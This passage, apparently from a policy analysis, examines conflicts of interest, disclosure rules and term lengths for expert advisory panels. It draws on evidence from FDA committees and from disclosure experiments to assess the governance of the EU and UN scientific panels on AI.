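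Cooper and Golec provide the main evidence that the near ban did harm. They found that members' average expertise fell sharply after the 2007 act and that votes for approval increased. Supporters of the act had worried that conflicted members were too favorable to drugs, so they would have expected votes for approval to fall.

Less experienced members may find it harder to spot weaknesses in a company's trial. Or the excluded experts may have been unusually critical, perhaps because most of their ties were to the sponsor's competitors. It is hard to attribute the increase to either cause because the FDA had switched to simultaneous voting two months before the act took effect, and the drugs under review may have changed too.

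The increase in votes for approval could have been an improvement if earlier committees had rejected too many good drugs. The later safety record shows no sign of a decline, since new boxed warnings became less common in Chan and Markou's data. The evidence that the FDA lost expertise is therefore stronger than the evidence that its committees gave worse advice.

The director of the FDA's drug center said in 2011 that the near ban on conflicted experts had made it difficult to fill committee seats with people experienced in highly technical areas. A coalition of 80 patient groups lobbied Congress to relax the ban, according to the Searle Civil Justice Institute. Patient groups have an interest in well-informed committees, but many also take money from drug companies.

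Several of the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed suggested that members' conflicts declined under the new rules after 2007, but there was no similar decline among public speakers. Committees still heard from speakers with company support, and may have had fewer specialists who could tell them what the testimony left out.

### Whether the FDA could have recruited better

Critics of waivers reply that qualified people without ties exist and that the FDA has not looked hard enough for them. GAO's 2008 report partly supports this view. FDA staff said that their best recruitment method was word of mouth, which can produce only so many names and probably leads to people much like the existing members. GAO concluded that the agency might have eased its difficulties by approaching more retired experts, university researchers, epidemiologists and statisticians.

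Statisticians are a particularly good suggestion because they can recognize a badly designed trial without ever having worked for a drug company. Retired experts may have fewer current ties, but their knowledge becomes dated, which matters more in a fast-moving field. Former members also gave GAO reasons for declining to serve that were unrelated to ties, including the preparation time, the financial forms and the bad publicity around some meetings. For such reasons, some of the people reached by wider recruitment would still decline.

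GAO did not test whether wider recruitment would work, but the FDA had paid Eastern Research Group to study the question a year earlier. The resulting study, *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007), examined 124 standing members at 16 meetings. It combined number of publications, years of experience and h-index into an index of expertise. A scientist's h-index is the largest number h for which h of their publications have at least h citations each.

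Members with waivers averaged 0.40 on the index, compared with 0.31 for members without them. This fits the idea of a shared pool, but the index measures a scientist's general prominence, so a famous heart specialist would score well even at a meeting about a skin drug. Publication rates also differ between disciplines, so a statistician might score lower than a clinical researcher and still be more useful to the committee.

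Members with waivers had a median financial interest of $14,500, and the size of the interest had almost no correlation with expertise. This suggests that an agency could exclude members with the largest interests and accept those with smaller ones without disproportionately losing its most expert members. A complete ban would remove more expertise, and the additional members excluded would be those with the least money at stake.

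The researchers then looked for replacements for 17 members with waivers. They identified 70 candidates, about four for each seat, whose index was at least as high as the average for members with waivers. They searched the candidates' journal articles for declared ties and judged that many would need waivers too. They called the prospect of a conflict-free panel "speculative" and warned of higher costs and delays.

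That conclusion is somewhat more pessimistic than the search results. Seventeen suitable people out of 70 would have been enough, provided their specialties matched the seats. The researchers did not contact the candidates, so could not know who would agree to serve. The FDA, which feared losing its most qualified advisers, also had a stake in the answer. The study does show that finding an eminent scientist is much easier than finding one who is also free of ties, available and expert in the right subject.

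Both reports describe recruitment before the 2007 act. The fall in expertise that Cooper and Golec found came after Congress had ordered the FDA to recruit more widely. This counts against the critics but does not refute them, because the agency may not have followed the order well.

Strict rules can also drive away people who might have been allowed to stay. In December 2011 the head of the French medicines agency refused to publish a working group's recommendations on antibiotics because several of its experts had ties to drug companies. According to *New drug regulations in France*, almost 40 experts then resigned from the group, far more than the several with conflicts, and this delayed an update of advice that dated from 2005.

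### Whether the best-informed reviewers are also the most biased

An index of publications cannot show whether a panel with more eminent members makes better decisions. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) came closer to answering that question by studying the committees of scientists who score grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). These reviewers had an interest in the success of their own field, not in a company. A reviewer might favor work related to their own because they understand it, like it or benefit when their field grows.

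Li separated expertise from bias by using the different effects they should have on these scores. A reviewer who understands a field well should give its good applications higher scores and its bad ones lower scores, while a reviewer biased toward the field will give all its applications higher scores.

She explained the method in an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), which covered almost 100,000 applications. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. To measure an application's quality, she counted citations to articles the applicant later published on the same subject. She could do this even for rejected applications, because scientists often applied with nearly finished research and published it anyway. She used only articles that appeared too soon for the grant to have affected them.

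Reviewers tend to cite good scientists, so to separate closeness to reviewers from quality, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve for four years and have more influence than temporary ones. In the draft, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality.

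Li found that reviewers were both biased toward work close to their own and better at judging it. In the published version, the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. Excluding closely linked reviewers would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by about 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). That loss is small, and if the bias were somewhat stronger, excluding these reviewers could raise quality instead. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, because mediocre work in a fashionable field can be cited often.

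*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) describes a blinded experiment in which reviewers whose work was closer to the applicant's gave harsher evaluations, so closeness does not always make reviewers generous. The closer reviewers may have known more about what could go wrong.

In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Camara and Kyle tried to separate skill from bias on FDA committees. They collected members' degrees, ages, specialties and publications, and looked for financial ties in journal disclosures and reports to the government. Members with ties published more and received more NIH grants. In their model, financial ties were associated with greater skill and a higher chance of voting for a drug, but removing the ties had only a small effect on how members voted.

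This result and Li's make it hard to argue that ties are harmless or that conflicted experts are no better than their replacements. But the two results don't estimate the same thing. A reviewer's affection for their own field may be weaker or stronger than a consultant's loyalty to a client, and only the consultant could remove the interest by giving up a contract.

### Bias and noise on small and large panels

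Whether a panel should accept some bias in exchange for expertise depends partly on how many members it has. Suppose each member estimates a danger on a ten-point scale, and the panel's judgment is the average of these estimates. Conflicted members share a bias that shifts all their estimates by the same amount, b, in the same direction. Every member also makes random errors that average zero. The variance of these errors, meaning their average squared size, is s for conflicted members and u for the others.

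If the panel has n members and a share c of them have conflicts, the expected squared error of its judgment is:

(cb)² + [cs + (1 − c)u] / n

The expected squared error of a panel's average score is the squared bias of that average plus the variance from noise. If half the members have a bias of half a point in the same direction and the rest have none, the average is biased by a quarter of a point. The noise shrinks as the panel grows because independent errors partly cancel out. The bias does not shrink if the share of biased members stays the same, because errors in the same direction do not cancel.

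Suppose b = 0.5, s = 1 and u = 4. Conflicted members then lean half a point in one direction, but their random errors are typically about one point, compared with two points for members without conflicts. With three members, the expected squared error is 4/3, or 1.33, for a panel without conflicts and 0.25 + 1/3, or 0.58, for a fully conflicted one. With 60 members, the panel without conflicts has the smaller error, at 4/60, or 0.07, compared with 0.25 + 1/60, or 0.27, for the fully conflicted one.

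| Panel size | No conflicted members | All members conflicted | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.58 | 0.58 (all three conflicted) |
| 9 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.33 (six conflicted) |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 (six conflicted) |
| 60 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.06 (six conflicted) |

With these numbers, a panel of 12 does equally well whether all its members have conflicts or none do. Smaller panels do better if all do, and larger ones do better with none than with all. The best number of conflicted members on any panel of six or more is (u − s)/(2b²), which is six here. On a panel of 60, the size of the EU's, excluding everyone with a conflict does almost as well as including those six, but in the EU panel's three-person teams, exclusion would more than double the expected squared error.

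This result depends heavily on the skill gap, which no study has measured in these units. If the replacements were almost as good, with u = 1.5, excluding conflicted experts would be better even in a group of three (0.50 instead of 0.58). In general, a panel without conflicts beats a fully conflicted one when (u − s)/n is less than b². Better recruitment lowers u, which helps small groups most because a weak replacement does the most damage there.

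The formula also assumes that every conflicted member leans the same way. If half of them leaned half a point towards "safe" and the rest leaned equally far towards "dangerous", their biases would cancel, and even a large panel would do better with them than without them. Because the formula treats errors in both directions as equally bad, it understates the harm of a lean towards "safe" when a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

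The weakest assumption is that members' errors are independent, which the jury theorem also requires. If the errors of every pair of members have a correlation of r, the noise for a panel without conflicts becomes u[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. With r = 0.2, the expected squared error of 60 members without conflicts rises from 0.07 to 0.85. For 60 conflicted members with the same correlation, it rises only to 0.46, because their individual errors are smaller. At any correlation above about 0.07, excluding conflicted experts makes the 60-member panel less accurate instead of more accurate.

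Correlated errors could also strengthen the case for exclusion. Experts who have all worked for one company may have seen the same selected data and absorbed the same assumptions. If only the conflicted members' errors are correlated, again with r = 0.2, the large panel's error is 0.46 with them and 0.07 without. An agency would need to know which group's errors are more correlated, and it can't learn that by counting financial ties.

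Members' judgments are most correlated when most members adopt the view of a few. If 57 members of the EU panel accept the conclusion of the three who read a company's documents, the panel of 60 is no more accurate than those three. A similar effect may help explain Li's result. NIH committees had about 25 to 50 members, and the illustration favors exclusion at that size, but up to three reviewers assessed each application first and presented their opinions to the rest.

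People who talk to each other no longer make independent errors, but a specialist who points out a flaw in a trial can improve everyone's estimate at once, which averaging cannot do. This fits Canen and Iaryczower's finding that discussion made FDA committees more accurate. Letting conflicted experts speak but not vote, as some FDA waivers have long allowed, is attractive because it keeps this benefit.

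FDA committee members seem to like the compromise of letting conflicted experts take part without a vote. In a 2024 survey of current and former members, 67% supported it, 23% would let conflicted experts vote and 10% would keep them out, according to Pink Sheet's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*. Only 414 of the 1,654 people contacted responded, and the firm that ran the survey prepares drug companies for committee meetings. A biased specialist without a vote could still persuade the others. The compromise probably works best when somebody else on the panel knows enough to challenge the specialist.

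## What disclosure does and does not do

An expert who discloses a tie usually keeps a vote, so other people have to decide how much the tie matters. Removing the tie and keeping the member away from the decision are separate steps from disclosure.

Suppose a member of the EU panel owns €50,000 of shares in an AI developer. She can report them to the Commission, whose officials can then restrict her role. The Commission can publish her declaration, so that journalists and other scientists also know. She can recuse herself from work on that developer's models but keep the shares. Or she can sell the shares, which is the only one of these steps that removes her financial interest. Any of these steps can happen without most of the others. For example, officials may know about a tie that is never made public, and a member who has publicly declared her shares in a company may still vote on its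 models.

Disclosure might improve a panel's advice by showing officials whom to recuse, by letting readers discount a conflicted member's opinion, or by making experts reluctant to take money they would have to report. Each of these can fail. Officials may do little with disclosure forms, and the University of St Andrews' *Conflicts of Interest* (2025) notes limited action against people who breach disclosure policies. Readers may not know how much to discount, since €50,000 of shares could sway a member heavily or not at all. Some may even trust the member more for being honest.

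Disclosure may also change how the panel member behaves. People who have disclosed a conflict may feel free to act on it, which psychologists call moral licensing. They may also overstate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it (strategic exaggeration).

### Advisers who cannot avoid a conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure on 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some students estimated the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others were advisers, who could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and gave an estimator a written suggestion. Estimators always earned more for accurate answers. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but the rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high. About half of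 these conflicted advisers had a note on their report disclosing this incentive.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results in full. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of an estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
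| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Conflicted advisers suggested values $4 higher when a note disclosed their conflict. Estimators strayed further from the advice when they saw the note, but only by about $2.50, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their errors grew significantly larger, and their earnings fell, though the fall in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

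The average estimate in the disclosure group was almost exactly right, but mostly by luck, because the students tended to underestimate the jars and the inflated advice offset this. Averaging many of these estimates would have worked well, but anyone relying on a single estimator would have done worse than without disclosure.

Estimators may have discounted too little because of anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. In another experiment described in the dissertation, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the US population, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or too low. Some students also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The warnings had no significant effect.

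Coin jars are an unfamiliar subject, so the researchers repeated the test with four houses near the campus, which had sold for an average of about $190,000. Each adviser worked with the same estimator throughout, and advisers in the disclosure groups wrote out the disclosure by hand. Conflicted advisers suggested an average of $236,137 when they did not disclose their conflict and $255,394 when they did.

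In 2019 Sunita Sah ran a direct replication of Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, using house prices. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict. Like the original researchers, Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made the estimators, the people being advised, less accurate. When she combined the two studies, however, estimators earned less with disclosure. The evidence that disclosure can make advisers more biased is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the people they advise.

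### Advisers who can turn the conflict down

In these experiments the researchers imposed the conflict, but a scientist can often refuse a consulting contract. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested whether having that choice matters. Their advisers knew how many dots were filled in on a large grid, and advised partners who could see only a small part of it. The partners earned $5 if they came within ten dots of the right number. When advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure backfired again. Those who had to disclose overstated the number by 92 dots on average, compared with 29 for those who did not.

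In the second experiment, advisers could choose to earn money for their partner's accuracy instead. Without disclosure, 63% chose the payment that created a conflict, compared with 33% when they knew their partner would find out. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of partners who came within 10 dots rose from 14% to 35%.

In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, the share who accepted the conflict fell similarly, from 39% to 16%. Voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well, with about 24% accepting it. But the researchers told partners whenever an adviser chose not to disclose, and in real life people may not notice a missing declaration.

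The benefit of disclosure came from advisers who turned down the conflicted payment and so had no conflict to disclose. Disclosure did not improve the advice of those who took the payment. In the third experiment, they overstated the number of dots by about 145 whether or not they had to disclose.

Disclosure can deter experts from forming ties only if they know beforehand that they will have to disclose them. The EU's form covers the previous five years, so applicants to the first panel may have had to declare ties they formed before the AI Act existed, when it was too late to avoid them. The form could still deter people who hope to join in 2028 from forming new ties, but it might also discourage them from doing useful work, such as testing unreleased models for a developer.

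### How far a panel resembles the laboratory

The students in the jar experiment had one adviser and little information of their own. A public agency usually has its own analysis and hears from several experts, some without ties. That should help, because Cain and colleagues found in 2011 that people were better at discounting biased advice when they saw it directly alongside unbiased advice. A panel can offer that comparison only if it includes a subject expert without ties.

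Unlike anonymous students, panel members have reputations to protect, which may restrain them. But in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations at stake, and they still concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse.

Professional norms probably matter more. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought they were expected to put clients first, and increased it when they thought self-interest was normal. Most scientists on a public panel presumably see their job as giving honest advice, so moral licensing may be weaker among them than among students who are told they will earn more for a higher guess.

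But officials may also find it harder to discount the opinion of a respected scientist on a panel. An adviser who inflates the value of a jar knows the estimate is too high, whereas a scientist with a company grant may sincerely believe the company's model is safe. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

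A trial with expert reviewers suggests that readers may not discount work at all when its authors disclose conflicts of interest. In *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John and colleagues (2019) tested whether disclosures affected reviewers' ratings of nearly 1,500 papers submitted to *Annals of Emergency Medicine* over four years. The disclosures had no effect on any of the quality ratings.

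The reviewers considered conflicts important and believed they could correct for them. Yet the scores they said they would have given under the other condition averaged 2.67, almost the same as their actual average of 2.69. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that they lacked clear guidance on how a conflict should affect their ratings. They could also examine the methods themselves, and a study's funding doesn't change whether its methods are sound. Officials who receive an expert's opinion about a frontier model may have much less to check it against.

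### What the FDA does not publish

The FDA has had decades to develop its disclosure system, but the public still sees only part of what panel members disclose. Members report their interests on a confidential form before each meeting. If the FDA grants a waiver for a financial conflict under Section 208 of the federal criminal code, US law requires it to publish the type and size of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting.

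The FDA handles appearance issues, such as a close relationship with someone who has a stake in the outcome, under a separate ethics rule. It has never posted the permissions it grants under that rule, known as Section 502 waivers or authorizations. Kanter and Mankowitz report that the agency issues them at 27% of meetings. The figure appears to come from a review of 385 meetings that Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, describes in a paper on advisory committees. It counts meetings where at least one voting member had this permission, so the share of members involved is much smaller.

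At the 17 opioid meetings that GAO examined, the FDA granted seven appearance authorizations and one financial waiver. Anyone reading the published waivers would have learned about only one of these eight permissions. Some of the others may have involved ties to patient groups that take company money, which members often failed to mention at meetings. FDA officials told GAO that federal ethics regulations generally prohibit them from publishing the authorizations, and if that is right, the agency cannot fix this gap alone.

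The hidden conflicts may not have affected many votes. In 2024 testimony for CSPI, Lurie described a study he had done with colleagues while working at the FDA. It covered meetings from 2008 to 2014 and found no association between Section 502 conflicts and votes. He called this reassuring but acknowledged that the study had limited statistical power. Outside researchers would struggle to repeat the study without the unpublished records.

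The law also requires the FDA to issue guidance on how it decides which financial conflicts to allow. By March 2026, the guidance was more than 13 years late. GAO recommended that the FDA set a date for publishing it and explain its current method in the meantime. The department that oversees the FDA agreed.

### Payments after the vote

Even complete publication of panel members' interests would miss money they receive later. Charles Piller's investigation for Science (2018) used federal records of company payments from 2013 to 2016 to examine 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. Forty of the doctors had received more than $10,000 in personal payments or research support from the drugs' makers or competitors. Twenty-six of these had received more than $100,000, including seven who had received more than $1 million.

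Advisers who expect such payments may be tempted to please a company even without an explicit bargain. The FDA told *Science* that members must disclose a "prospective employer" but not payments they anticipate. Disclosure of anticipated payments would be hard to require, because an adviser may have only a vague idea that a favorable vote won't hurt their career.

The payments do not show that any member sold a vote. Many of these doctors were prominent specialists who would probably have received money without joining a committee. It would be stronger evidence if members who voted yes later received more than members who voted no, or more than similar specialists who never served. The totals in the investigation do not allow either comparison.

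Much of the money also came from competitors, which had less obvious reason to reward a vote for a rival's drug. One cardiologist served on a committee that reviewed AstraZeneca's antipsychotic Seroquel. He or his university later received more than $63,000 from AstraZeneca and $1.3 million from its competitors. He said the expectation of future support had not influenced his assessment.

*Science* also looked for earlier ties among the 17 doctors who later received the most money. Eleven had acknowledged support from competitors in journal articles published around the time they advised the FDA, and five of them had also acknowledged support from the maker of a drug they reviewed. The FDA had not publicly noted any of these ties or issued waivers for them. Either the doctors had not reported the ties or officials had decided the ties were harmless. Two doctors said they had reported theirs,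 but the FDA could not find one doctor's disclosure forms and refused to release the other's on privacy grounds.

Publishing all the forms would help outsiders tell an adviser's omission from an official's decision. It would not stop payments after an adviser's service ends, because that would require restrictions that apply after service. Some medical organizations already ask people who write treatment guidelines to avoid ties with affected companies for a period afterward. David Kessler, a former FDA commissioner, told *Science* that banning future payments would be complicated but worth discussing, even if the government lost some experts as a result.

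The EU's AI panel has the same weakness, because its rules would not stop a developer from hiring a member the month after they left. By then the Commission would no longer publish the member's declaration, so it would be harder to compare the new job with their earlier ties.

### Public databases and confidential review

International scientific bodies differ widely in how much they publish. Tucker and colleagues compared the European Medicines Agency, the World Health Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in their July 2026 criticism of the UN AI panel. The table adds the FDA and the two AI panels.

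| Body | How it handles members' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Searchable public database of individual disclosure forms |
| World Health Organization | Disclosure of members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Confidential individual disclosure, reviewed by a standing committee |
| FDA drug committees | Confidential forms; public financial waivers but no public appearance authorizations |
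| EU AI Act Scientific Panel | Public declarations for the members, in one PDF |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | Disclosure to the UN; no individual declarations with the first report |

Confidential review can be enough for recusal, because only the people who decide on it need to know about the tie. Experts may also be more candid about a spouse's investments if they know the form will stay confidential. But readers cannot take a tie into account when they weigh the panel's judgment if they don't know about it. Confidentiality also weakens deterrence, since an expert who would be embarrassed to see a consulting fee reported in a newspaper may not mind telling a committee about it.

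A public database lets outsiders look for mistakes, much as *Science* did when it compared the FDA's announcements with journal articles. A declaration published before a meeting lets people object while officials can still replace the member, whereas one published with the final report can only help readers interpret the advice.

The EU panel is closer to the European Medicines Agency than to the IPCC. The European Commission publishes members' biographies and declarations in a single file. This is far more open than the FDA's confidential forms, although searching online for a member's name may not bring up the file. The file is also less useful when a team of three writes an opinion and readers do not know which three of the 60 declarations to check.

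### The proposals for the UN panel

Tucker and colleagues favored itemized public declarations, the most open of these approaches, for the UN panel. They said that the missing declarations were not evidence that donors or companies had captured it. Their objection was that the public had to take its independence on trust. They made five proposals:

1. Publish a method for assessing evidence, choosing priorities and handling minority views, including what counts as consensus.
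2. Publish meeting summaries, records of deliberations, submitted evidence and responses to expert feedback.
3. Present competing views where members disagree, and state how confident the panel is in each conclusion.
4. Publish all members' declarations and the amounts and conditions of all funding. Set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal, and pay attention to balance in author teams.
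5. Pool or ring-fence contributions so that no government's money pays for a particular output, and separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat.

The panel could adopt the first three itself, but the other two depend on governments and the UN Secretariat. The fifth concerns a disagreement that predates the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments wanted to draw on the wider expertise of UN bodies that work on AI, so they did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. Tucker and colleagues report that the secretariat sits within that office anyway.

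Only the fourth proposal covers members' interests, and it says disclosure is not enough without a committee to act on what members disclose. That fits the experiments, in which disclosure did little for people who had no good way to use it. There is less evidence on how well standing committees work. Graham and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on conflicts of interest in biomedicine and called for more evaluation of policies other than disclosure.

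Some influence would not appear on members' disclosure forms. The UN panel's first report warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the report itself relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, such as benchmark scores. Such evidence could mislead even a panel whose members had no ties at all.

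The UN acknowledged "conflicts" after the Byline Times allegations in September 2026 but did not say which members have which ties. Individual declarations would reveal the most about the academic members, whose grants, shares and consulting work are hard to see from a list of names and employers.

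## Fixed terms, term limits and rotation

Disclosure and exclusion only work if somebody identifies a member's conflict of interest. Rules on length of service apply to every member, so they can limit influences that disclosure forms miss, such as growing trust in a company's staff, but they also remove members who weren't influenced in this way.

### Types of term

A fixed term is a period of service with an end date set in advance. It is renewable if the appointing body can reappoint the member when it ends. A term limit caps the number of years or terms a person may serve. The EU panel has fixed, renewable terms but no term limit for ordinary members, so someone appointed in 2026 could still be serving in 2040.

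Staggered terms end at different times. The EPA's Science Advisory Board used to work roughly this way. It had about 45 members who customarily stayed for six years, so seven or eight would leave in a typical year. However, all seven current members of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee serve the same term, which ends in 2028.

Rotating tasks among members changes what they do but not who sits on the panel. For example, the EU panel could have a new rapporteur each time it examined a model from the same developer. Under the European Commission's regulation, officials assigning tasks consider expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and security. They do not have to rotate the work, so the same three people could examine every model from one developer for as long as they served.

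### Arguments for and against turnover

The worry about familiarity is most developed in auditing. *The Case for and Against Mandatory Rotation of Audit Firms* (2024), from the Texas accountants' association TXCPA, warns that auditors with a long-standing client may rely too much on what the client tells them. Similarly, a panel member who has met a developer's safety team a dozen times may stop asking how it ran its tests. Some of that trust may be deserved if the earlier results held up, but the member may not notice when the company comes under new commercial pressure.

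Long-serving members may also defend their old opinions. Someone who told officials in 2026 that a danger was remote may find it awkward to say the opposite in 2030, whereas a successor has no earlier statement to protect. Auditing researchers call this benefit of rotation a "fresh look", and Federsel (2024) examines it in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*.

Members' knowledge can also become outdated, and this matters more in AI than in most fields. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) noted in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* that most independent scientific panels work on subjects where the science moves slowly. But length of service is a poor measure of how current someone's knowledge is. An active researcher in their sixth year on the panel may know far more about the latest models than a newcomer who retired from research in 2023, but a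 term limit would remove the active researcher.

The main drawback of turnover is the time new members need to learn the job. The Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 current and former FDA committee members in 2024. About 71% said they had lacked basic knowledge of the regulatory process and how the agency makes decisions. Most new members received no set training except on ethics and conflicts of interest, and some who were not doctors or scientists said they had known nothing about statistics or trial design. The sample is small. An introductory course, which the federation recommends, would probably solve much of the problem without longer terms.

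If a newcomer needs six months to become useful, that is a quarter of a two-year term but only a twelfth of a six-year one. The number of meetings also matters. The EU panel held three in roughly its first six months, and at that rate a member would attend only about 12 in a full term.

When members leave, a panel also loses what they remember of its earlier work. Suppose a developer promises in 2027 to fix a weakness before its next release. A member who heard the promise can ask in 2029 whether the company kept it. If every member who heard it has left, the panel depends on permanent staff to remember the promise and mention it. The EU panel's staff come partly from the AI Office, so rapid turnover could give officials more influence over the experts who are supposed to advise them independently.

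### The reappointment problem

A member who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it, which on the EU panel is the Commission. Suppose that eight months before her term ends, a member is considering a vote for a qualified alert that the AI Office does not want. Even if nobody threatens her, she cannot tell whether the vote would count against her, because there are no criteria for renewal, and she may decide not to risk it. If officials wanted support for action against a company, the same incentive could push her to vote for a weakly supported alert.

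Members appointed for a single long, non-renewable term never have to seek renewal, whereas someone who serves six years in two-year terms has to win it twice. The drawback of a single six-year term is that the appointing body must keep a lazy or incompetent member for all six years or find grounds for dismissal. A long term also gives members little protection if officials can easily remove them before it ends.

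How much the prospect of reappointment influences members depends on how much they want to stay. EU panel members are paid only for particular tasks and most have other jobs, although the seat also brings prestige and contact with regulators. At the FDA, 82% of the members interviewed by the Federation of American Scientists found the conflict-of-interest process too demanding, largely because of repetitive paperwork, and it had discouraged some of them from continuing. Members who are glad to leave have no reason to fear displeasing the agency, but those who seek another term may be the ones who care most about getting it.

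A member who cannot serve again no longer has reappointment as a reason to please the Commission, but may start thinking about the next job, and has a reason to please the industry if that job might be with an AI developer. This problem is worst with short single terms, because more members leave each year. A panel of 60 with single two-year terms produces an average of 30 former members a year whom a developer could hire, compared with ten if terms last six years. A long non-renewable term therefore works best with restrictions on jobs after service, and the EU panel has no such restrictions.

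Morse and colleagues proposed excluding anyone with ongoing direct ties to industry or government from the UN panel's expert committee. But a council of 40 governments would approve the experts for renewable two-year terms. If the council also decided on renewals, even experts with no government employer would depend on governments for reappointment every two years. Morse and colleagues deliberately accepted some indirect political influence because they thought it would make governments more likely to use the panel's work.

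### The arithmetic of staggered terms

If each member serves a single term of T years and the terms are evenly staggered, 1/T of the seats change each year. Members' service so far is spread evenly between zero and T years, so the average is T/2. With six-year terms, one-sixth of the members leave each year and the average member has served for three years.

If all members start T-year terms on the same day, their average service rises from zero to T years by the last day. Over the whole term, the average is T/2, the same as on a staggered panel. Staggering keeps a panel from losing all its experience at once.

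Staggered terms also slow anyone trying to change the panel's views by choosing its members. The table shows this for a panel of 60, where a majority is 31 and nobody serves a second term.

| Terms | Seats that change | Average service so far | Appointment rounds needed to replace a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, all together | 60 every two years | Rises from 0 to 2 years | One |
| Six years, all together | 60 every six years | Rises from 0 to 6 years | One |
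| Three years, staggered | 20 a year | About 1.5 years | Two |
| Six years, staggered | 10 a year | About 3 years | Four |

With staggered six-year terms, an official would need four annual rounds of appointments to choose a majority, and might have left office by then. If all the terms end together, the official can choose a majority in one round.

This protection has a drawback if the panel has developed a bad habit, such as accepting developers' test results without checking them. Newcomers to a staggered panel are always in the minority and may copy existing members. Newham and Midjord's finding that first-time FDA panel members tended to side with the votes already cast supports this concern. Replacing everyone at once would bring a fresh perspective, but no one would remain to explain which old habits were worth keeping.

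### When the EU and UN terms end

The terms of all 60 EU panel members end in mid-2028, as do those of any replacements for members who leave early. The reserve list expires then too, so the Commission will need a new call for applications if it wants to recruit from outside the current panel. The Commission also sets the number of seats for each term, up to 60, so it could appoint a smaller panel. The new members must recommend a chair and vice-chair at the start of the term. If most of them are newcomers, they will have to recommend people they hardly know.

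The Commission could stagger the panel without changing the length of its terms. If it renewed 30 members in 2028 and let nobody serve more than two terms, 30 seats would go to new members every two years from then on. If officials chose the 30 most agreeable members, the reappointment problem would return. Drawing lots within each area of expertise would prevent that, although it would sometimes keep a weak member and lose a strong one.

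The terms of the UN panel's 40 members also end together, in February 2029. The panel must report every year, so its successor would probably owe a report within months. The current members managed this, publishing their first report about five months after their appointment. But a completely new panel would have to settle its methods again, and no member would know from experience what had gone wrong with earlier reports.

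Negotiators had considered staggered terms. *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, describes the first draft, which Costa Rica and Spain circulated in March 2025. That draft divided the panel into an Expert Committee of 20, appointed by the Secretary-General, and an Advisory Committee of 40, elected by the General Assembly. Under the text, which the International Chamber of Commerce reproduced in its response, members of both committees would serve three years, renewable once, except that the first Expert Committee would serve two years "to ensure staggered appointments" and continuity.

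This would have staggered the two committees' terms, but not the terms of members within each committee. The Expert Committee's terms would have ended after years two, five and eight, and the Advisory Committee's after years three, six and nine. Whenever one committee changed, the other would have been at least a year into its term. But all 20 experts, who were to oversee everything the panel published, could still have left on the same day.

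By May the two committees had become a single panel of 40 with three-year terms. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a 20-person appointment committee would choose the members. The Plenary on AI, a new subsidiary body of the General Assembly, would elect half of that committee from governments' nominees, and the Secretary-General would appoint the rest. Neither the UN General Assembly's June draft nor the final resolution in August contained a clause on staggering or renewal. The drafters may have dropped the staggering clause simply because the committee it referred to no longer existed.

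The General Assembly could restore staggering when it reviews the panel's terms of reference. For example, it could appoint 13 members for one year, 13 for two and 14 for three in 2029, and give their successors three-year terms. Then 13 or 14 seats would change each year, and the panel would never again consist entirely of newcomers.

### Standing and temporary members at the FDA

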